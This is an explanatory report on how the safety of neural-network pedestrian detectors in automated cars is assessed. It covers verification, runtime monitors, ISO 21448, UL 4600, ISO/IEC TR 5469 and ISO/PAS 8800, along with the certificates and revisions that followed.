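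Formal verification, the mathematical proof that Burton and colleagues assessed, works best on small networks with few inputs, such as a controller that reads a handful of engine measurements. Dong and colleagues note that methods based on exact solvers scale poorly. SMIRK's detector is a small version of YOLO but still has about 7.5 million parameters and processes camera images of 360,000 pixels each. Bloomfield and colleagues share the earlier doubts about proofs for individual images. They think verifying some vision networks against the properties that matter for safety may be impossible, and see more promise in verifying networks that plan a route or manoeuvre.

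One way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to run it several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers differ. To use this as evidence, a team must show that the answers differ more when the detector is wrong, including on images unlike the training data.

Runtime monitors can use such signals while the car is driving, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend them to reduce reliance on the learned component. If a monitor catches 99% of dangerous misses, the detector can be a hundred times less reliable. But by the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 300 independent misses, all of them caught, to support the 99% figure, and a good detector produces few real misses to test with. Testers must also count the monitor's own errors, which in SMIRK outnumbered the false detections it removed.

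A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. When an image is unfamiliar, slowing down is a better fallback than carrying on without braking. The German SafeWahr project, which ended in 2024, developed one monitor for the driving situation and another for the perception function. TU Clausthal's *Successful Completion of the SafeWahr Project* lists the inspection company TÜV Rheinland as a partner, so the work involved assessors as well as developers.

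### Does AI need its own integrity level?

Engineers also disagreed about where a network's error rate belongs in a safety standard. In 2019 Putzer proposed a quantity for AI, λ_AI, similar to the hazard rate that functional safety engineers use for other systems. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the proposal had no concise definition. They noted that the German standards body DKE was concentrating on development processes and the product's life cycle.

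Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of TÜV Rheinland, argued that AI needs no special integrity level, because a hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box and sets the level by what happens if the system fails. Standards treat software errors as systematic, but Braband and Schäbe regarded a trained network as a statistical model that will be wrong some of the time. They therefore proposed giving it part of the rate already allowed for dangerous random failures. If a system may fail dangerously 10⁻⁸ times per hour, for example, engineers might allow half of that for hardware and half for the network.

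This gives the number a clear meaning but makes it no easier to measure. With half the budget, the network would need 600 million failure-free hours. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million hours for the lowest level in IEC 61508 and 300 million for the highest, and say that such totals are hard to reach in practice. An assessor must therefore examine the model itself. Good summary statistics can conceal the wrong model, which Braband and Schäbe illustrate with four famous small data sets that have almost the same averages, spreads and fitted line. One follows the line, one is clearly a curve, and in each of the other two the fit depends on a single unusual point.

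Their remedy is less convincing for a pedestrian detector. They cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough, and suggest using such a network where safety matters. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the data are sufficient. Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. They can calculate the error rate exactly because they know the measurement's distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of street scenes.

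A third position is that integrity levels do not suit AI at all. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, considered whether machinery standards could add tables of recommended AI methods for each integrity level. Those methods should be as effective as the existing ones for ordinary software, but the standards never state how effective the existing ones are, and their numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults.

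Adler and Klaes also compare the target for the highest level, one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, with typical error rates for image classifiers and similar models, one in ten to one in 1,000. The comparison is rough, because a car may recover from an error in a single frame, but even the lowest of these error rates is at least ten times the target. They recommend an assurance case for each system, in which developers justify the measures they chose. This avoids a table that nobody could calibrate, but assessors must judge each argument without a common threshold.

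### Work since 2025

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) still say that the conditions a car may meet are too varied to test exhaustively, and that many safety arguments are inherently statistical. The researchers, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, apply their framework to end-to-end driving, the approach Salay and colleagues advised against in 2017. They divide the safety case into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then look in each phase for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. Engineers must also record "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and either answer them or accept them as residual risk. This can expose missing evidence, but it does not reduce the number of miles needed to establish a failure rate.

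Safe AI Engineering, a German successor to KI Absicherung, runs from March 2025 to February 2028. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the project has a budget of €34.5 million and should provide the basis for a uniform, traceable proof of safety that can support regulatory approval. *Trustworthy autonomy*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), puts the public share of the budget at €17.2 million and describes the aim as a new standard for safeguarding AI-based vehicle functions.

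## How did standards bodies respond between 2018 and 2024?

ISO published the second edition of ISO 26262 in 2018, after researchers had described in detail where machine learning did not fit the first. The new edition added a part on semiconductors but did not address trained components. In a technical report, ISO/IEC (2024) stated that mature functional safety standards did not yet cover AI, and cited ISO 21448 as an example of a standard that covered some of it. Standards bodies mostly addressed machine learning in separate documents such as ISO 21448.

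### A second standard beside ISO 26262

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in these documents. The second edition of ISO 26262 still defines hazards as caused by malfunctions, so a car counts as safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

ISO 21448 treats functional insufficiencies separately from systematic faults, the category that includes design errors and software bugs, because the two need different measures. Code reviews can catch a bug, but engineers have to explore many driving situations to learn that a camera confuses shadows with people. The standard acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. A missed pedestrian could arguably count as a malfunction, since no designer intends it.

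The first version of the new document (ISO, 2019) applied mainly to emergency braking and to driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, where the driver must keep watching the road. It listed machine learning among the functions that might fail to comprehend a situation. The objectives at the start of each clause were binding and the rest was guidance, so a company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them.

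The full standard of 2022 covers every level of automation up to Level 5, where the car needs no driver, and has a new clause on monitoring cars after sale. Its table of hazard causes has a separate row for functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, which was not in the draft that ISO (2021) put to the vote.

### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

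| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario is a sequence of events on a particular road in particular conditions, and it can be hazardous for one car but harmless for another with a better camera. Engineers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. They evaluate Area 2 by testing scenarios they can describe, and Area 3 by looking for scenarios nobody has described.

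ISO's own example is an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle on a motorway. With some invented details, the scenario could move between areas like this:

1. **Area 3.** The detector cannot reliably tell a large sign from the back of a lorry when the sign appears low over the road. This is a functional insufficiency. A sign just beyond the crest of a hill is the triggering condition, but nobody has thought of it.
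2. **Area 2.** On a long test drive, the car brakes hard at such a sign. Engineers reproduce the event in a simulator and vary the slope, the light and the size of the sign until they know which combinations cause braking.
3. **Still Area 2.** They estimate how often drivers would meet these conditions and how often the braking would cause a crash. The risk is too high, so they retrain the detector and require the radar to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard.
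4. **Area 1.** They repeat the tests and find that false braking at such signs is now rare enough to accept.

Retraining makes the last step less reliable. The new detector may ignore the sign but also miss a white lorry that the old one recognised. The lorry scenario has moved from Area 1 to Area 3, and the engineers will discover this only if they repeat their earlier tests as well as running the new ones.

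Engineers can estimate how often a car would meet an Area 3 scenario, even though nobody can count those scenarios. If test cars cover 3 million kilometres on representative roads without revealing a new hazardous scenario, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about one per million kilometres. The estimate applies to the version of the detector they tested.

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before release. They describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. The robotaxi tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the rear half despite detecting it, and crashed into the rear. The crash, on a public road, moved that scenario from the standard's Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) to Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios).

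They also object that the standard concentrates on crashes. A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure may avoid collisions, but it can block a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but a list of crash scenarios would leave out the risk of delaying emergency services.

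The guidance on machine learning grew between versions. The 2019 document has an annex of about two pages on "off-line training", meaning training that developers complete before they install the network in the car. The 2021 draft has about six pages on the implications of machine learning, and the final standard also covers them in an annex. All these annexes are informative, so they give advice, not requirements.

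### *Safety First* and the documents that followed

In July 2019, eleven companies, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published a paper called *Safety First for Automated Driving*. They collected principles for designing and testing automated cars, with an appendix on deep neural networks. One of their goals was a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers.

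Koopman and Widen consider that goal inadequate by itself. A fair human baseline is hard to find, and a good average can hide concentrated harm. Eleven of the 74 San Francisco incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district.

ISO developed the industry paper into a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, in 2020. It then began work on a replacement, ISO/TS 5083. This is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but ranks below a full International Standard. According to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), the specification covers the design, verification and validation of cars at Levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves under some conditions. The draft had an annex on AI. Simkin expected the specification to be published by the end of 2023, but it came out in 2025.

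### UL 4600

The American standard UL 4600 also concerns self-driving cars, but its central requirement is a safety case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces it to a talk Mike Wagner gave in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Wagner ran the company Edge Case Research and had written with Philip Koopman about testing autonomous vehicles. After the talk, Underwriters Laboratories, a standards organisation, started the project with Koopman as lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts approved the standard, which was published on 1 April 2020.

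"We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman said. Developers may use any sensors and any algorithm, but they must explain in a prescribed way why the result is safe. Most of the document's 281 pages list topics to consider, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads on fresh black tarmac. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that range from mandatory to recommended. These grades resemble those in ISO 26262's tables, but they apply mainly to the topics the argument must address.

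Hoss and colleagues found that developers must report at least the false negative and false positive rates for perception. UL 4600 does not prescribe the tests that produce these figures. Developers also define what "safe" means for their vehicle, but must then argue that the vehicle meets that definition. ISO 26262 leads engineers to treat each hazard separately, whereas UL 4600 addresses the vehicle's total risk and highly recommends adding up the individual risks.

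The requirement for a safety case came from older safety engineering. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from the British Defence Standard 00-56. Koopman compared the approach to standards for medical devices such as infusion pumps. *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues, 2019) presented this approach at SAFECOMP, where the Bosch and York researchers also published.

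An independent assessor must check conformity, but the assessor may be an employee of the developer. There is no special certificate. Developers do not have to publish their safety cases, or even announce that they comply, so the public may never learn how strong a case was.

### Indicators that test the argument on the road

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the safety case after the car goes on sale, using safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how these indicators work. Engineers choose something to measure, set a threshold and link the result to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers must respond.

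A safety case might claim that a detector finds at least 999 in 1,000 children at dusk from 40 metres away. Whenever the car first detects a child at a shorter distance, software can check the recording to see whether the child was already in view at 40 metres. If too many of these children were, the claim fails, even if the car braked in time and nobody was hurt.

This is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before an accident, whereas a count of collisions is a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends checking what leading indicators predict against what later happens.

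An indicator can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. The dusk measurement, for example, would not include a child the car never detected. Ratiu and colleagues, two of whom worked at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, therefore suggest adding indicators that monitor the other indicators. One records every accident that happened without any warning from the lower levels of the safety case.

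They also question whether the response can come soon enough. If an error occurs once in a million kilometres, a single car driving 100 kilometres a day would take about 27 years to encounter it on average, while a fleet of 10,000 would encounter it about once a day. The fleet reveals the error quickly, but other road users remain exposed every day until the developer responds. The developer can lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or withdraw them while engineers retrain the network. Ratiu and colleagues present this as initial work, so it clarifies the reasoning behind the indicators but does not show how well they prevent accidents.

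### Classes of AI and levels of use

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers functional safety and AI in every industry. It proposes that engineers classify an application in two ways, first by how the AI technology relates to existing standards:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of it, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest.
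- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently.

A single product can contain components from more than one class. The ordinary software libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

The usage level describes what the AI does. The car examples below are illustrative.

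| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make its decisions automatically | A pedestrian detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of such a system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that helps diagnose a dirty camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that sets the thresholds for braking |
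| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the car needs emergency braking |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

At Level D, ordinary functional safety principles are enough for every class. At the other levels, they are enough only for Class I. Class II needs additional requirements that depend on the level, and the report offers no solution for Class III. At Levels A1 to C, the network may not continue learning after development.

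ISO/IEC works through an automotive example, a deep network that processes camera images. It assigns the network to Level A1 and Class II. The engineers list the properties they need, starting with how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image, and match each to methods and measurements. For that first property, they specify the data and the labelling rules, such as having a third person relabel a random 10% of the images. This gives assessors something to check, but it substitutes a description of the data for the missing definition of a pedestrian, as Salay and colleagues had suggested in 2017.

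The example also gives too little support for choosing Class II over Class III. ISO/IEC places the network in Class II because methods exist for each property, but this does not show that the methods reduce the risk enough.

While ISO/IEC was still drafting the report, the two German experts who wrote for KAN criticised both scales. The usage level does not reflect how dangerous the whole system is, so a network that controls a slow warehouse robot could have the same level as one that controls a car. The technology class depends on whether existing standards cover the technology, although the report was being written because those standards do not address AI. The experts thought the report's discussion of the properties of AI systems, such as their complexity and how easily people can understand them, would be a better basis for assessing risk. The published version kept both scales.

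A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC planned to follow it with a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows the specification leading to a harmonised European standard, which manufacturers could use to demonstrate compliance with EU law.

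### Prescribed techniques or an argument

None of these documents gave car makers a table of recommended techniques for each integrity level, like those ISO 26262 provides for ordinary software. With such a table, a team knows what to do and an assessor can check whether the team did it. But writing one requires knowing which techniques work well enough for each level, and Adler and Klaes doubted that anyone could work this out for AI. The technology was also changing quickly, and Underwriters Laboratories chose a flexible standard partly because the industry had not settled on one design.

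A standard that requires a safety argument can cover techniques that did not exist when the committee wrote it, but it also leaves much of the work to the developer. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division and a member of the UL 4600 panel, said that nobody could "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". Two developers might also set different limits on how often a system may miss a pedestrian, and both produce a well-structured safety case.

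### A new document or a new edition

Committees also had to choose between amending ISO 26262 and writing something new. Radlak and colleagues warned in 2020 that a separate standard would take years and might contradict existing ones. They were largely right about how long it would take. In 2022 KAN expected TR 5469 in the middle of that year, but it came out in January 2024. Simkin expected ISO/PAS 8800 by March 2024, but it came out that December. An amendment might have been just as slow, since national bodies would have had to agree to change a standard that the whole industry already used.

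The standards also contradicted each other, though mildly. A "hazard" in ISO 26262 comes from a malfunction, while in ISO 21448 it comes from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. UL 4600 counts property damage as a loss, but ISO 26262 excludes it. Some problems also fall under more than one document. If a worker forgets to mark a child in a training image, the omission resembles a systematic fault because a person made a mistake during development. If the network then misses children, the result is a functional insufficiency. A team needs to decide which process will cover the problem, or the people responsible for each may leave it to the other.

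*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to show how deficiencies in a perception component can cause dangerous behaviour even when engineers have rated it QM, below the lowest ASIL. It recommends applying functional safety, SOTIF and AI standards together.

### The start of ISO/PAS 8800

In 2021 ISO started a new document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment as *ISO/NP PAS 8800 Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal described principles compatible with both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The new document would address gaps in ISO 26262, harmonise the ideas in the annexes of ISO 21448 and TR 4804, and build on TR 5469, which was still a draft. The committee would not limit it to particular AI techniques or vehicle functions.

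The proposal included data requirements, testing methods and the evidence that a safety argument needs. ISO had chosen to leave the text of ISO 26262 unchanged and supplement it with a separate document, which would be a publicly available specification rather than a full standard.

On 24 September 2021, ISO (2021) submitted a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 to GRVA, the United Nations working party where officials negotiate international regulations for automated and connected vehicles. An ISO expert introduced it under "other business". The working party noted a link with another item on its agenda and agreed to receive updates at a later session.

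## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask for, and does it certify a neural network?

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, three years after the proposal. A company that follows it builds a safety argument for each AI system in a car and does the work needed to support that argument. The specification does not set an error rate that a network must achieve. The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that AI has so many uses, and changes so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptable residual risk. Companies announced several certificates in 2025 and 2026. Most cover how a company organises its work, and none was announced as an assessment of a trained network.

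### Scope

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electronics that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. According to ISO's abstract, it covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. For example, a detector might miss a child because it saw too few children in training, because a programmer made a mistake in the software that runs it, or because a memory chip failed. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also applies to some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

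Several things fall outside it:

- Hazard analysis stays at the level of the whole vehicle, under the existing standards. The AI team starts with safety requirements that other engineers have already derived.
- Equipment outside the car is only partly covered. If a roadside camera tells a car about a pedestrian, the specification covers the effect on the car but not the development of the camera.
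- There are no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, such as an assistant that writes code. A separate clause does cover the tools that developers use to build and train a model.
- The specification concentrates on machine learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods, with deep neural networks as ISO's own example.

The last exclusion matters for pedestrian detection, which usually relies on deep networks. Developers of these networks get general principles and some advice in annexes that contain no requirements.

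### Requirements and design

The clearest published example of the specification in use is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which restates many of the binding requirements and applies them to a network that detects stop signs. Richard Hawkins, of the University of York, is AMLAS's first author and a member of the British committee that mirrors ISO's. The stop-sign figures below come from his example, and the pedestrian versions are illustrative.

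The vehicle's engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many images the camera takes of each, and how many detections the decision software needs before it acts. Hawkins arrives at three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The third requirement is ambiguously worded, but it seems to require that 99% of frames have no false detections.

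Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses or show how 95% was calculated from it. The Waterloo researchers had criticised earlier safety cases for the same gap. The limit on false detections also depends heavily on the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, an error in 1% of frames means one false sign every ten seconds, so the software that receives the detections must discard isolated ones. Hawkins suggests that the car could use its GPS position to judge whether a stop sign is likely. That would not work for pedestrians, because maps do not show where they are.

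The team must also define the input space, meaning all the inputs the network should handle. The definition describes both the world, including roads, weather and light, and the data, including the size and resolution of the images. To claim that a detector finds children at dusk, the team would need to state how dim the light may be and what the camera records in that light.

If the detector meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the team must report this to the vehicle's engineers. This is one of the more useful rules, because those engineers can then limit the car's speed or keep it off the road in poor light. Under a purely statistical target, good results at noon could hide bad results in poor light.

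In the design phase, the team must justify its choice of AI technology and define "sufficient measures" to meet the requirements. It must also check for differences between the computers used in development and those in the car. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann raised the same concern in their 2017 safety case.

The requirements then have to become measurable. Hawkins chooses a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit. Fit is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

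A box can fit well and still give an inaccurate position. Suppose the software judges a pedestrian's distance from the height of the box. A box that is 5% too short still scores 0.95 for fit, but at 80 metres it places the pedestrian about 4 metres too far away, whereas Hawkins's limit for signs is 1.2 metres. Hawkins recognises this and says the team must calculate distances from the video to show that the score is strict enough.

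To save time, the example starts from a network from an autonomous truck, and Hawkins considers the driving scenes similar enough. Participants in the Swedish workshops had warned that a truck's camera sits higher than a car's, so a team detecting pedestrians would need to check that the old training does not make the detector worse at finding small children close to the car.

### Data

The specification treats a data set much like a component with its own life cycle. The team must state what the data should contain, trace this to the safety requirements, and analyse how gaps in the data could make the detector unsafe.

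Hawkins uses about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that do not exist in Britain and confirms that the camera is comparable. These steps do not add British signs that are missing from the German images, or account for British signs usually standing on the other side of the road.

The data must also include every workable combination of six conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, concealment and damage to the sign. Hawkins lists three or four levels of each, which gives

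4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

With 43 classes, there are 74,304 cells to fill, more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible, and the team creates artificial images for others, with mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. Even so, many cells would hold one image or none. The levels for ambient light are "normal", "bright" and "dark", so a team that copied them for pedestrians could again overlook dusk.

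The stop sign example also avoids the specification problem that Salay and colleagues raised, because it refers to British regulations that define each road sign. No regulation defines what a pedestrian looks like, so a team would have to choose its own categories of age, clothing, posture and mobility aid, and argue that it had left out no important group.

### Testing and safety analysis

Each test needs a pass/fail criterion, and the team must test the network alone and as part of the larger system. Engineers choose test cases with methods ISO 26262 already lists for software, such as testing at the boundaries of the permitted range. In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the network assemble the verification images and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

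Fog is the hardest condition for the camera in the example. The team adds artificial haze to images and finds that the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not convert this level into a visibility distance. The network should do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, but the example contains no measurements of human drivers. If the network fails in thick fog, the team may have to ask the vehicle's engineers to restrict the system to lighter fog.

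The result also depends on how realistic the simulated fog is. Some training images contain artificial fog, and if the test uses a similar method, the network may have learned to handle simulated fog better than real fog. Darkening a noon photograph to imitate dusk has the same weakness, since real dusk adds camera noise, headlights and blur.

A separate clause covers safety analysis, which looks for the causes and consequences of insufficiencies. ISO's August 2024 draft includes an example of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an older safety engineering method. Engineers diagram how the parts of a system control one another, list control actions that could be unsafe, and look for ways each could happen. In a system that brakes for pedestrians, one unsafe action is braking too late for a child. The network might have missed the child, or the tracking software might have dropped the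 child when a parked car blocked the view, which testing the network alone would not reveal.

### The argument and monitoring

The team puts the evidence from all these steps into an assurance argument and adds to it as the work proceeds. The specification discusses numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. An annex offers an argument pattern for networks that learn from labelled examples. In the draft, this pattern includes "assurance claim points", which Burton and colleagues used in 2019 to mark where an argument needs further support. One concerns an assumption, another a step of reasoning, and a third a piece of evidence.

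The third kind would be the most useful for the dusk claim. The team would have to explain why its test images of children represent the children the car will meet. The specification gives this explanation a place in the argument, but does not make the images easier to collect.

Work continues after the car goes on sale. ISO's contents list includes collecting data from the road, judging new risks, retraining and reapproving the network, and periodically re-evaluating the argument. Hawkins does not work through this stage. A manufacturer could record each time the detector finds a child late, much as it would for a safety performance indicator under UL 4600, and repeat all the earlier tests after retraining.

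### What happened to the 2017 recommendations

The table compares ISO/PAS 8800 with the main recommendations that Salay and colleagues made in 2017 and that Salay and Czarnecki extended in 2018.

| Recommendation | Result in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Count harm from the way people and vehicles interact as a hazard | Left to vehicle-level standards, though one clause covers preventing misuse |
| Require tools that find faults specific to machine learning | Broadly adopted, through classes of root cause and a safety analysis of the data |
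| Accept a partial specification, with data requirements and a measure of coverage | Mostly adopted, but with no minimum coverage |
| Require techniques by their purpose | Largely adopted, with an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 |
| Use machine learning only inside separate components | Dropped as a restriction |
| Show that ordinary programming could not do the job | Absent from the requirements Hawkins lists |
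| Show that the network relies on features that cause the right answer | Reduced to optional advice on checking features |

ISO/PAS 8800 most closely matches the recommendations about process and data. Those that would have restricted what developers may build, or required them to understand a trained network, mostly appear as advice or not at all. A strict rule about causal features would have excluded nearly every deep network, because nobody can interpret one well enough to comply. The similarities do not prove that the committee took its ideas from Waterloo, because other groups had made comparable proposals before ISO began work.

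The developer still chooses the metric, the threshold and the conditions to test. The requirements use words such as "sufficient", "adequately" and "reasonable", and an assessor must decide what they mean in each case. TÜV Rheinland, which helped draft the document and now sells training and audits, tells customers that the requirements "are not always clearly defined". One company could require its detector to find children in 95% of frames and another in 99%, and both could comply if their arguments satisfied an assessor.

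### Certificates

Compliance therefore means that a company carried out the required activities, produced the documents and made a case that an assessor accepted. Inspection companies have certified quite different things:

- In April 2025, the German inspection company DEKRA certified the AI development process of MUNIK, an automotive safety firm. MUNIK (2025) called this the world's first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate.
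- In August 2025, SGS-TÜV Saar certified the AI safety process of the car maker Geely after several audits, as described in SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025).
- In March 2026, SGS-TÜV Saar certified a chip design from Synopsys. Suriyanarayanan (2026), in *World First*, presents it as the first certificate for a product.
- In May 2026, XPeng announced a certificate from UL Solutions. Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Earns ISO 8800 Certification* (2026) does not specify what the assessors examined.
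- In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate, for management processes at the research and development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned car maker.

A process certificate is evidence that a company has a sound way of working, but it does not show how well any particular detector finds pedestrians.

The Synopsys certificate covers a product that protects data travelling over the car's internal network, so that nobody can alter or replay the camera's images on their way to the computer. The product does not recognise objects in those images. Suriyanarayanan reasonably argues that AI cannot be trusted if its data cannot be, but a neural network can still miss a child in images that arrive unaltered. Suriyanarayanan also describes ISO/PAS 8800 as focusing on verified product behaviour, but assessors used it to judge processes for the Geely and Dongfeng certificates.

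Certificates under older standards have similar limits. VeriSilicon (2025) announced an ISO 26262 certificate at ASIL B for a processor design that runs neural networks. The certificate covers the hardware, which can do arithmetic reliably whatever network it runs. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD issued its first certificate for developing automatic emergency braking to Mobileye. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the audit checked the development process against ISO 21448.

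Some assessors have close ties to the work they assess. SGS-TÜV Saar also helped write ISO/PAS 8800, which gives it expertise but also a commercial interest in a specification that creates demand for audits. Inspection companies have long helped write car standards. Cole's *NVIDIA Launches DRIVE AI Systems Inspection Lab, Achieves New Industry Safety Milestones* describes a laboratory where NVIDIA inspects partners' systems that run on its own platform. An American accreditation body has approved the laboratory, whose scope includes ISO/PAS 8800.

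### The UN rules

A certificate under ISO/PAS 8800 is separate from the type approval a car needs before sale in Europe. TÜV Rheinland says only that evidence gathered under the specification "may also be relevant" to type approval and product liability.

The UN regulations that many countries use for type approval mostly cover one function each. The NVIDIA laboratory's list includes Regulation 152 on emergency braking, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and Regulation 171 on systems that help a driver steer and control speed. UN negotiators drafted a general regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer could include its ISO/PAS 8800 argument in the safety case, but that case would have to cover the whole driving system.

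### The revision

ISO/PAS 8800 is already due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Two proposals for new parts, also as publicly available specifications, failed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) records that ISO abandoned the second on 16 March. By then, ISO (2026) had received a proposal for a series of full International Standards, called ISO 8800.

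ISO registered the first two parts of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as projects on 7 October 2026. *Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods, including machine learning. Those parts could supply the detail on deep networks that the present specification lacks, but the rules most relevant to a pedestrian detector may therefore come last.

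Work began on 2 June 2026 on two technical reports, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The first should provide more worked examples. If the second produces agreed metrics, they would make it easier to compare two detectors, but a technical report could not impose a maximum miss rate.

A separate ISO standard, published by November 2026, addresses the reliance on simulation. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as a shared way to show that virtual test results are trustworthy. That would help a team that can test dangerous scenes involving children only in a simulator.

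### Cars driven by a single model

Hawkins's example assumes that a car has a separate detector whose output engineers can check. An end-to-end system may have no such detector, and no internal output that an engineer can read as "child, 40 metres ahead". In that case, engineers have no detections to check against a requirement to find children in 95% of frames.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude end-to-end networks, because it does not restrict developers to particular methods. It requires a safety analysis of a system's outputs, but requires one of its internal parts only "where reasonably practicable". A developer could argue that analysing the inside of an end-to-end network is not practicable, and instead test whether the car slows down in time. This test is closer to what matters for safety, but evidence takes longer to collect, because a single drive towards a hazard, which gave dozens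 of frames for testing a detector, now counts as one trial. Engineers also have less information for working out why the car failed.

Vision-language-action models take in instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images, and produce driving actions and often a written explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard that earlier safety cases for automated driving did not address. A passenger might tell the car to reverse, and the car might obey without checking what is behind it.

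Yu and colleagues built a safety case for SimLingo, a model of this kind that drives in a simulator. They based their hazard analysis on five functions, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They extended the analysis to "safe events", in which the car should do as the passenger asks. From this they made two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

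The second pattern is easy to overlook because refusing an instruction may seem cautious. Yu and colleagues justify it partly by the penalty points SimLingo would otherwise collect in the simulator. A stronger reason is that a passenger may tell the car to stop after seeing a child the camera has missed.

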